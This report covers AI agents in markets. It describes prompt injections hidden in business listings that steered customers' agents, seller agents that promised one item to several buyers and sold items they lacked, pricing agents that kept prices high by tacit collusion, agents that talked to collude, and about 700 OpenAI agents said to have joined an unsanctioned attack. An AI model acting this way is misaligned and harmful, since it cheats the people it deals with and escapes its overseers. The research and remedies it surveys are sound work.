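The opening price can also affect the final price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that agents bargaining over a camera generally settled on a higher price when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. The average price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer.

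### False claims and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. One restaurant claimed a Michelin guide listing, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Other descriptions contained a prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent reading it. The milder version was an instruction to customers' agents to always choose this restaurant. The stronger version was an emergency notice claiming that the health department had closed a competitor and that the FBI was investigating others.

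Both kinds of injection worked completely on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, which sent every payment to the cheating business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews. This would have been a mistake even if the claims had been true, because the customers had asked only for certain items and amenities at the lowest price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the ordinary sales tricks, but the stronger injection sometimes worked on it. Microsoft's paper counts GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but Microsoft's web article calls it much more vulnerable than Gemini.

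Planted instructions still worked on many models in 2026. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that bargained for a user while protecting the user's private information and limits. Depending on the model, the agents obeyed 5 to 57 percent of the instructions hidden in the other side's messages. Even the lowest rate is attractive to a dishonest seller, which can send the same message to a thousand enquiring agents and expect about fifty to obey.

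Advertising can influence agents without any hidden instructions. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the influence of a marketing cue by how much more a seller using it could charge without becoming less likely to make the sale. If a badge lets the seller charge $3 more, the badge is worth $3. The agents responded to some cues and not others, in a pattern that did not fully match how people respond. Different models partly shared this pattern, so a seller that learns what works on one model may be able to use it on others.

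### Anthropic's market among colleagues

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price and in what style. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without checking with the employees.

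Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants didn't know about this difference, or which copy would count, until they had answered a survey. The copy that counted was all-Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

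The agents did this without any fixed protocol for haggling. Afterward, 46 percent of participants said they would pay for such a service. The agents also made mistakes that a quick question to the owner would have prevented, such as when one bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it received $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. In two of the markets, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer, for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. These estimates could be somewhat too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, so part of the price gap may come from Opus being better at spotting good opportunities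 rather than from haggling.

Instructions to haggle hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, but they had also told their agents to ask for higher prices. After Anthropic adjusted for those higher asking prices, the remaining difference was about $1 and could have been due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less either. So a participant with Haiku couldn't make up for the weaker model by telling it to haggle hard.

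Although everyone started with $100, as in the equal-budget auctions described earlier, the better agents gave their users an advantage. But a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, whereas a customer who bought the wrong meal in Microsoft's market got nothing for the money.

### Did people notice the worse deals?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

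The fairness ratings may be weak evidence for this. If the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user who sold for too little and paid too much would rate some deals low and others high. Their average could be close to 4 even if they noticed every bad price.

Two other survey results don't have this problem. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to pass the usual test of statistical significance. With so few people, the survey can't rule out that they noticed a modest difference. In an ordinary market, the difference would be harder to notice because people would never see what another agent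 could have got them.

The participants were also unusual in that they had volunteered, worked for the company that makes the agents, and were trading with colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial. A firm that sells to strangers would have more reason to exploit a weak buyer.

### Does the bargaining gap persist?

Agents may stop taking the first offer as models improve, since better training or a better model can correct this mistake. The bargaining gap may persist because it depends on how the two sides compare. If both improve equally, the stronger one may keep its advantage, and companies will probably keep selling cheap models alongside expensive ones.

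The gap varies a lot between experiments. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with a weaker agent paid only about 2 percent more than they would have with a strong one. That figure covers only 39 negotiations that every pairing of models completed, so it leaves out any sales the weaker agents lost.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured how much of the possible joint profit agents lost when they bargained over supply contracts. The flagship models lost 1.11 percent and always reached a deal. The weakest group lost 8.98 percent, including 3.19 points from failed deals and 1.65 from irrational ones. These figures don't show who gets the larger share when a strong agent bargains with a weak one. Nobody seems to have repeated Anthropic's experiment with newer models to find out.

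### Sellers that promise the same item twice

Agents might cheat less when they trade repeatedly, because a cheated buyer can warn others. Microsoft and Anthropic did not test this in their markets. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market that recorded ratings and past trades. They ran it three times, each time with 100 agents for 30 simulated days, using GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. They then copied each market, put one of five models in charge of 20 of the agents and continued for another week.

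The platform doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so sellers have to remember what they have promised. With ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, for example a phone to one buyer at $200 and to another at $210. This may have been poor bookkeeping more than dishonesty, and a platform could prevent it by reserving items automatically. When Wang and colleagues added sales targets and deadlines, every model tried to promise the same item twice more often.

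They also told the 20 agents to exploit other traders. The share of agreed sales that were completed even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition rose from 15.4 to 33.4 percent, and reached 55.5 percent for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from items the sellers had never owned. A sale counts as completed only once the buyer's agent confirms it, so the buyers' agents were approving these deals. Buyers could rate and report sellers, but cheating was still profitable, at least in the first week.

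### Agents in real shops

Real purchases by agents are still rare. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail purchases from start to finish in 2026. Americans spent more than ten times as much online on Cyber Monday alone. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Salesforce in which 31 percent of consumers had tried a personal agent but only 8 percent had let AI buy something for them.

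Early attempts to sell inside a chatbot did badly. OpenAI introduced a checkout within ChatGPT in September 2025 and scaled it back six months later. Walmart found that shoppers were only a third as likely to buy there as when they clicked through to its own site, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*. One reason was that they feared five items would arrive in five separate boxes. Walmart now lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, a simple form of the payment limits covered in a later section.

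Adobe found that visitors who came to American shopping sites from AI services on Cyber Monday 2026 were 72 percent more likely to buy than other visitors. *KI-Shopping* (etailment, 2026) points out that these visitors followed a link from an AI service, and that the figure doesn't show how often AI handled the whole purchase. Quantum Metric found that in the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01 percent of visits from AI services led to a purchase, compared with 3.82 percent of all visits. Automated shopping agents placed far fewer orders than people did.

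None of these figures can show whether agents in real shops take the first offer or lose out to stronger negotiators. Finding out would require records of the offers each agent received, when they arrived and what the other side would have accepted.

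## Collusion and instability in agent markets

The buyers' agents in the last section overpaid because of their own mistakes. Buyers can also overpay because the sellers' agents keep prices high together. The sellers' agents can do this without any agreement or messages between them, if each expects its rivals to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Economists call this tacit collusion.

### Why a seller might not undercut its rival

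Much of the research uses a simulated market from a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply, and both set a new price in every period. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) calculates two benchmark prices for this market. If each seller considers only the current period, both charge 1.473, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.925.

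With about 100 potential customers, each seller earns 33.75 per period at the monopoly price of 1.925 and 22.29 at the competitive price. If one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, the seller that cut its price earns 41.17. Each seller therefore has an incentive to undercut the other in a single period, similar to the incentive to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Now suppose the market continues indefinitely and the rival responds to any cut by charging 1.473 from then on. Undercutting gains 7.42 once and loses 11.46 in every later period. Let δ be the value a seller places on a unit of profit in the next period compared with one today. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

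*C* / (1 − δ) ≥ *D* + δ*N* / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*)

where *C* is the profit at the high price, *D* the profit from undercutting and *N* the competitive profit. Here the threshold is 7.42 / 18.88, or about 0.39, so even a fairly impatient seller would keep its price up.

The formula shows that high prices can last, but not that agents will learn to charge them, because charging 1.473 in every period is also an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues therefore let two algorithms learn by trial and error using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is after each recent set of prices. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish a price cut with lower prices and then raise prices again over several periods.

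These algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of practice periods, and competitors could easily exploit them, so many economists doubted that firms would use them. Language models don't need this practice.

### Language models as price setters

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. It wasn't told how customers would respond to prices or that its competitor was a computer, and the two agents couldn't communicate.

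Fish and colleagues told every agent to maximise long-run profit, then ended the instructions in one of two ways. In one version, they warned against actions that "undermine profitability". In the other, they suggested trying aggressive prices and pointed out that a seller usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. They ran each version 21 times.

With the second ending, prices in the last 50 periods averaged 1.689, nearly halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With the first, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the maximum. Yet when asked, agents with the first ending also answered that lower prices sell more. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first ending with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, or 70 percent of the way to the monopoly price.

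One reason may be that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the agent choose its price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The notes therefore influence the price, but each change is less than a tenth of the gap between the two benchmarks.

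The agents also punished each other less than the theory requires. With the first ending, an agent whose competitor had cut its price by 0.10 charged about 0.01 less in the next period. If the competitor kept its price down, the response would grow to about 0.02. At that rate, a seller that cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66 would still earn about 39 per period after its rival had responded, compared with 33.75 before the cut. The agents might respond more strongly to a large cut than to the small changes behind this estimate. But the high prices may depend more on the agents' fear of a price war than on a real threat of one.

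If so, a bolder competitor should do well, and there is some evidence that it does. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the first ending with one that had the second, the agent with the second charged less and earned more. But it might have earned even more if both agents had had the first ending, so the result doesn't prove that a firm would gain by switching to the second.

### Other markets, and agents that can talk

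Fish and colleagues also found collusion in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. The colluding agents keep their bids low, so the seller loses instead of the customers. Unlike the colluding bidders in the VCG auction described earlier, these agents don't need a false name or a secret deal.

Other markets have Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total supply determines the price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested language-model agents in such a market with several products, and the agents divided the products among themselves. For example, if two firms could each make both tea and coffee, one might leave coffee to the other in return for having tea to itself. A regulator that only compared the two firms' prices could miss this, because the firms would no longer sell the same product.

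These experiments deliberately prevented agents from talking to each other, but agents in real markets often can. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, in which agents running simulated vending businesses could communicate and did so to collude. Agents can also coordinate in unwanted ways that don't involve prices. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack in July.

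### Would it happen among real sellers?

The simulated market has two sellers that use the same model, while real markets have more sellers and more variety among them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that such differences make tacit collusion fragile. The condition above suggests why, since it has to hold for every seller. A single impatient seller with a δ of 0.3 will undercut the others. A seller that can't see its rivals' prices also can't tell when to punish them, so they risk less by undercutting it.

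Keppo and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They made agents patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
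| Patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Larger and smaller version of the same model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues measure prices from the competitive price, which falls as sellers are added. This helps explain why the figure for three sellers is higher than expected, given that more competition should lower prices. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the competitive price with two sellers and 46 percent above it with three. Three agents took longer to settle on a high price than two, and five never did.

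Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm disrupts collusion entirely, because the algorithm can't interpret the other seller's signals. Prices in those runs never settled at a high level, but when the algorithm kept learning, customers still paid 8 percent more than the competitive price. That is slightly more than they paid in the runs with unequal data, which Keppo and colleagues count as medium collusion. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

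Fish and colleagues had run similar checks, and prices stayed high in all of them, including those with random changes in demand, products of unequal quality and agents with different instructions. The changes in demand were very small, however, and moved the benchmark prices by less than 0.1 percent. When agents were also told to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. This seems to conflict with the effect of impatience in the table. The most likely explanation is that a stated preference for early profits is a much weaker instruction than a short time horizon.

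The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. This suggests that the effect is real but depends on sellers being similar. Language models could make sellers more similar, because many firms rent the same few models and may copy one another's instructions. Five shops on a street are probably safe from collusion if each uses a different system, but less so if two chains own all five.

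High prices attract new sellers, which should also help bring prices down. None of these experiments let a new firm decide whether to enter, so they can't show how long high prices would last before one entered.

### Testing remedies

Garra tried three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, using Fish and colleagues' market and instructions. Without a remedy, the first ending led to an average price of 1.730. The second led to 1.398, below the competitive price, whereas with GPT-4 it had led to 1.689. The tendency to collude therefore depends on the model as well as the instructions. The table gives the results for the first ending, with seven runs per row.

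| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.473 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.582 | 1.473 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.473 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.325 | about 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The warning changed only the instructions. The damages changed the profit that each agent saw:

reported profit = actual profit − φ × *X*

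Here φ is the chance of detection, which rises with the average price in the market, and *X* is the seller's accumulated overcharge. The design comes from Joseph Harrington's theory of cartels, in which a fixed fine does not affect the price a cartel finally settles on. The fine is the same for a small overcharge as for a large one, so a cartel that accepts the risk may as well charge the most it can. Damages that grow with the overcharge remove this incentive.

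Garra didn't tell the agents about the damages, and their notes contain no clear sign that they noticed a regulator. They learned that high prices earned them less. A real regulator would find these damages harder to copy, because Garra could calculate the competitive price from a known demand formula, while in most markets nobody knows that price. A regulator that estimated it too low would penalise honest sellers.

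The third seller had the largest effect even though it picked prices at random around 1.47 and did not try to undercut the others. Some of this effect is ordinary competition, since a third product takes customers from the first two. Garra also doubts that prices below the competitive level are a good target, and calls the results exploratory because the study used seven runs per condition and a single model.

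Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responds to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. This is the easiest remedy to apply, but the seller writes the instructions and profits from high prices, so it has little incentive to include one.

### What competition law covers

Tacit collusion is generally legal. American antitrust law prohibits agreements to restrain trade, but a firm that only watches its competitors' prices and adjusts its own has not made an agreement. European law also covers looser "concerted practices", but it still lets firms adapt independently to their rivals' behavior. This rule is sensible for human sellers, since no court could order a shopkeeper to ignore a competitor's prices. But it also means that two agents can charge nearly the same prices as a cartel without breaking the law.

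Proving intent would be hard in any case. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, and the answer was no. Several merchants could in good faith ask the same question, trust the answer and end up with collusive prices. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He was describing what the department expects of a firm's compliance programme, not a rule against tacit collusion.

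Recent rules mainly concern sellers that share software or data. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using rival landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, and to train its software on that data only once it is at least a year old. The experiment with unequal data gives this approach some support, because prices fell when one seller knew less about the other.

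Since January 2026, California has prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and it also forbids pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. None of these rules clearly covers two sellers whose separate agents watch each other's public prices, which is the case the experiments tested.

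### When agents react to one another too fast

Collusion makes a market too stable by keeping prices high when they should fall, but agents can also make a market unstable. The usual comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices, already down on the day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

According to a report by the two American market regulators, a large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. The program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of these contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This inflated the trading volume, so the selling program sold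 even faster. Each program followed its own rule correctly. Prices stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, which gave other buyers time to return.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues expect similar risks from AI agents, which are far more flexible than those trading programs. They predict "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants bargain ever faster to get better deals for their users. Agents that hand tasks to one another can produce a similar loop, even though a market for tasks has no single price that can crash.

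*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes two versions of this. In the first, agents that are barely qualified for a task keep passing it back and forth. In the second, one failure sets off a wave of reassignments that overwhelms the market. For example, suppose five agents have 10 tasks each and can each handle 12. If one fails and the market immediately re-auctions its tasks, spreading them as evenly as possible, two of the remaining agents get 13 tasks each and are overloaded. If they fail too, the last two agents face all 50 tasks.

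### Copies that fail together

Such a cascade is more likely if the agents are copies of one model. Suppose a firm has three agents, each of which fails on 10 percent of tasks, and uses the second and third as backups. If their failures are independent, all three fail on one task in a thousand, but if they are identical and fail on the same tasks, all three fail on one in ten. A planted instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

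Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero warn that a market that uses the most efficient agent for everything may lack the variety to survive such a failure. No single buyer has much reason to prevent this, since each does best by hiring the best agent for its own task. Variety can also cause problems. In the ambulance experiment described at the start, agents with different training failed to clear a path because they followed different rules. Ideally, agents would share rules for dealing with one another without sharing weaknesses, but nobody has shown how to achieve both in a real market.

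### Slowing agents down

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes several ways to slow reassignment, including a cooldown period before agents can bid for a task again. In the example with five agents, no agent would exceed the limit of 12 if the market held the failed agent's 10 tasks until the others had finished some of their own. But this delays the work, which may be unacceptable for an urgent task.

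A market can also charge a fee that rises each time a task changes hands, which stops agents from passing it around for tiny gains. If the fee doubles from 1 to 2 to 4, a switch that saves 3 is worth making the first two times but not the third. But the rising fee also penalises a delegator that has had bad luck with two workers and needs a third. A market could waive the fee when a worker has clearly failed.

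Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a single result should change an agent's reputation only slightly. Suppose a market hires only agents that score at least 0.8 out of 1. If a failure counts for half of the new score, an agent at 0.9 drops to 0.45 and loses all its work at once. If it counts for a tenth, the agent drops to 0.81 and stays in the market. The smaller weight also makes the market slower to exclude an agent that has become unreliable.

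Circuit breakers deal with more dangerous cases. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, software cancels its permissions and those of every agent working under it. This could itself start a cascade because it releases many unfinished tasks at once, so a circuit breaker works best with a cooldown. When a task fails, Tomašev and colleagues would let software reassign it automatically if its effects can be undone, but would stop the work or call a human if a mistake could be permanent.

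Human supervisors can't follow thousands of decisions per second. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three levels of oversight. Software watches the market and flags anomalies, a second automated system can freeze accounts or transactions while it collects evidence, and people decide the hardest cases. If both automated levels ran on the same model as the traders, however, they might miss the same problems.

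These proposals are untested in markets of language-model agents. The pause in 2010 is encouraging, but it stopped trading in only one contract on one exchange. Agents that trade on many platforms could keep trading on the others when one pauses, so the platforms would have to coordinate their pauses.

### Keeping trouble inside the agent economy

A more ambitious precaution is to limit how far trouble among agents can spread. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with each other. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. A fully sealed sandbox would be safe but useless, since nobody outside could benefit from the agents' work. In a fully permeable one, agents take part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading towards a permeable sandbox economy by accident.

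One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency and limit its exchange for ordinary money. A firm that keeps 2 percent of its funds in agent credits loses only that 2 percent if the currency collapses completely. Separate currencies for different purposes could also stop a failure in one agent market from spreading to others. But a separate currency limits only financial losses. If agents also schedule a hospital's deliveries, those deliveries stop when the market freezes, even if little money is at stake.

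Tomašev and colleagues expect the right degree of separation to vary by sector. Agents in high-risk sectors might have to prove themselves in a sealed environment first, while those in low-risk ones might not. They recommend small supervised trials, such as letting agents manage the energy supply of one university campus, before anything larger.

No single firm or regulator controls how permeable the agent economy is, because that depends on what everyone does. A firm that connects its agents directly to banks, suppliers and customers gains speed and bears only a small part of the losses if the whole market fails. Every firm has this incentive, so keeping the agent economy separate is itself a social dilemma. The firms would need some way to bind themselves to the limits they agree on.

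## Conditional commitments and programs that read each other

If a firm promises unconditionally to keep its agents within limits, its rivals can take advantage of it. The firm is safer promising to respect the limits as long as its rivals do. This is called a conditional commitment, and computer programs can make unusually precise ones because they can read each other's code before they act.

### Kinds of commitment

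A commitment device can remove an option or attach a penalty to it. An invading army that burns its boats, for example, removes its option to retreat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a player gains 1 by defecting, so any certain penalty above 1 is enough to deter defection.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish unilateral commitments, which one party can make alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several parties. Either kind can be unconditional or conditional on what others do.

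| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | A large firm adopts a technical standard that is costly to abandon | A firm binds itself to share its traffic data if its rival does |
| **Multilateral** | Two firms sign a contract to share their data for a year | Two firms sign a contract to share their data whenever traffic is heavy |

Unilateral, unconditional commitments are the easiest to make because a party only has to do something that is hard to reverse. Conditional commitments are harder because they bind a party to a more complex pattern of behaviour.

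Several unilateral promises can add up to a joint agreement. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a compact among American states to elect the president by national popular vote. Each member state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise, so no state risks acting alone. The compact doesn't require a constitutional amendment.

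As the first section showed, B cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if A promises to cooperate on the condition that B does too, and defects if A's promise is unconditional. The unconditional promise leaves A worse off, with a payoff of 0 instead of the 1 it would have received without the promise.

### When each promise depends on the other

A's conditional promise works if A can see what B does before A acts. If both players make conditional promises and act at the same time, the promises may not determine what happens. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) illustrates this with two people planning a holiday. If each promises to do whatever the other does, both going and both staying at home are consistent with their promises. If one promises to do whatever the other does, and the other promises to do the opposite of the first, no outcome is consistent with both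 promises.

Bastianello and Ismail add a rule for such cases. If one consistent outcome is at least as good for everyone as every other consistent outcome, the players get that one. Otherwise the promises count as a disagreement, and everyone receives the worst payoff in the game. When both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, this rule selects mutual cooperation. But the players need a way to apply the rule, such as a trusted third party or a computer that receives both promises.

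### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed another solution in 2004. Each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's text before choosing an action. The text is fixed before either program runs, so a program can respond to it without waiting for the other to act.

Let *p*(*q*) be the action that program *p* chooses after reading program *q*. If A submits *p* and B submits *q*, A's payoff is

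*U*ᴀ(*p*, *q*) = *u*ᴀ(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*))

The two programs form a program equilibrium if A can't raise its payoff by replacing *p* and B can't raise its payoff by replacing *q*.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 2. A player that submits anything else faces defection, so it gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and neither trusts the other.

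This program is safe because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But if B's engineers add a comment or rename a variable, the texts differ and both programs defect, even though they follow the same rule. To keep cooperating, rival firms would have to agree on the exact text in advance and install every update at the same moment.

### Simulating the other program

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. It could run the other program and copy the result. But if programs A and B both do this, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on forever.

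Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 with a small amount of randomness. His program cooperates outright with probability *e*. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), this makes cooperation about as robust as it is between programs that search for proofs, but no proof search is needed.

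When two such programs meet, each new simulation has a chance *e* of ending the chain. The chain always ends with a decision to cooperate, and each program copies the decision of the one it simulated, so both cooperate every time. On average, each program's chain contains (1 − *e*) / *e* simulations, which is 9 if *e* is 0.1 and 99 if *e* is 0.01.

A program that always defects can exploit the outright cooperation. It earns 3 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise:

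3*e* + 1 × (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*

Cooperating with Oesterheld's program earns 2, which is more than defecting earns when *e* is below one half. When *e* is 0.1, a defector earns 1.2 and the program earns 0.9. A smaller *e* reduces the program's loss against defectors but requires more computation.

The other player also can't gain by cooperating only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability *q*, it earns 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*, which rises with *q* as long as *e* is below one half.

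The method is harder to extend to larger groups. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and each of those would simulate two more. Unless *e* is at least one half, the simulations may multiply without end, so the players would need a more elaborate design.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that try to prove how the other program will behave. Andrew Critch and colleagues later analysed a version that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects.

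When two copies meet, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which in turn depends on whether the other finds a proof. Despite this circularity, both succeed if they can search through long enough proofs. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

Let *P* be the statement that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of *P* exists, both copies find it and cooperate, so *P* is true. Anyone can establish this by reading the code. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P* itself. The argument uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself:

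1. Let *S* be the sentence "if *S* is provable, then *P* is true".
2. Suppose *S* is provable. Then the system can also prove that *S* is provable, by checking the proof. Together with *S*, this proves *P*. So if *S* is provable, *P* is provable too.
3. The code ensures that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. So if *S* is provable, *P* is true.
4. Step 3 has just proved *S*. So *S* is provable, and *P* follows.

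This version ignores the limit on length. Critch and colleagues showed that the argument still works when the limit is high enough.

The proof-seeking program never cooperates with a defector, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. The table compares it with the other two programs. Each cell lists the payoff of the program in the left column first, and *e* is 0.1.

| | Against a copy | Against the same rule in different words | Against a program that always defects | Against a program that always cooperates |
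|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compares texts** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Simulates** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0.9, 1.2 | 2, 2 |
| **Seeks a proof** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Small changes to the proof-seeking program can have surprising effects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, examine a version that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of this version defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier. Finding a proof that both will defect would make them defect, and by Löb's theorem this means they can find one.

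Critch and colleagues left open what happens when this lenient program plays against the proof-seeking one. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for their formal system using symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program produces the other, so the two must take opposite actions. The proof-seeking program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while the lenient program cooperates and gets 0.

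The outcomes of some match-ups are still unknown. A program may cooperate only because its own search for a proof has failed. To cooperate with it, the proof-seeking program has to prove that this search fails, and that proof may exceed the length limit on its search. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an open problem in logic.

The search is also far too slow to run in practice. Duclaux and colleagues proved their results instead of running the programs, and their computer-checked proofs take up about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language-model agents. The proof-seeking program mainly shows that safe and robust cooperation is possible in principle.

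### Many equilibria, including bad ones

Adam Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that, with suitable conditional commitments, two players can sustain any outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Economists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games that game theorists knew before anyone published it.

The proof uses a threat, as in the pricing games of the last section. Each player commits to its part of the chosen outcome if the other makes the matching commitment, and otherwise to whatever hurts the other most. In a repeated game, such a threat works only if players care enough about future profits. With conditional commitments, the punishment comes in the same round, so even a player that cares nothing about the future has reason to comply.

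In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 2, so it can be an equilibrium, but so can a much less equal outcome. Suppose B always cooperates and A cooperates only 60 percent of the time. A then earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and B earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If each player's program defects whenever the other player submits anything other than the expected program, neither can gain by switching, because even B would then get at most 1.

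Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always defects, no program earns A more than 1.

Larger groups can get stuck in even worse outcomes. Under Bastianello and Ismail's rule, a disagreement gives everyone the worst payoff. They show that any outcome can then be an equilibrium among four or more players, because the players' commitments can be arranged so that a change by any one player causes a disagreement. For example, ten firms could be stuck in an arrangement they all dislike, with no firm able to escape it by acting alone.

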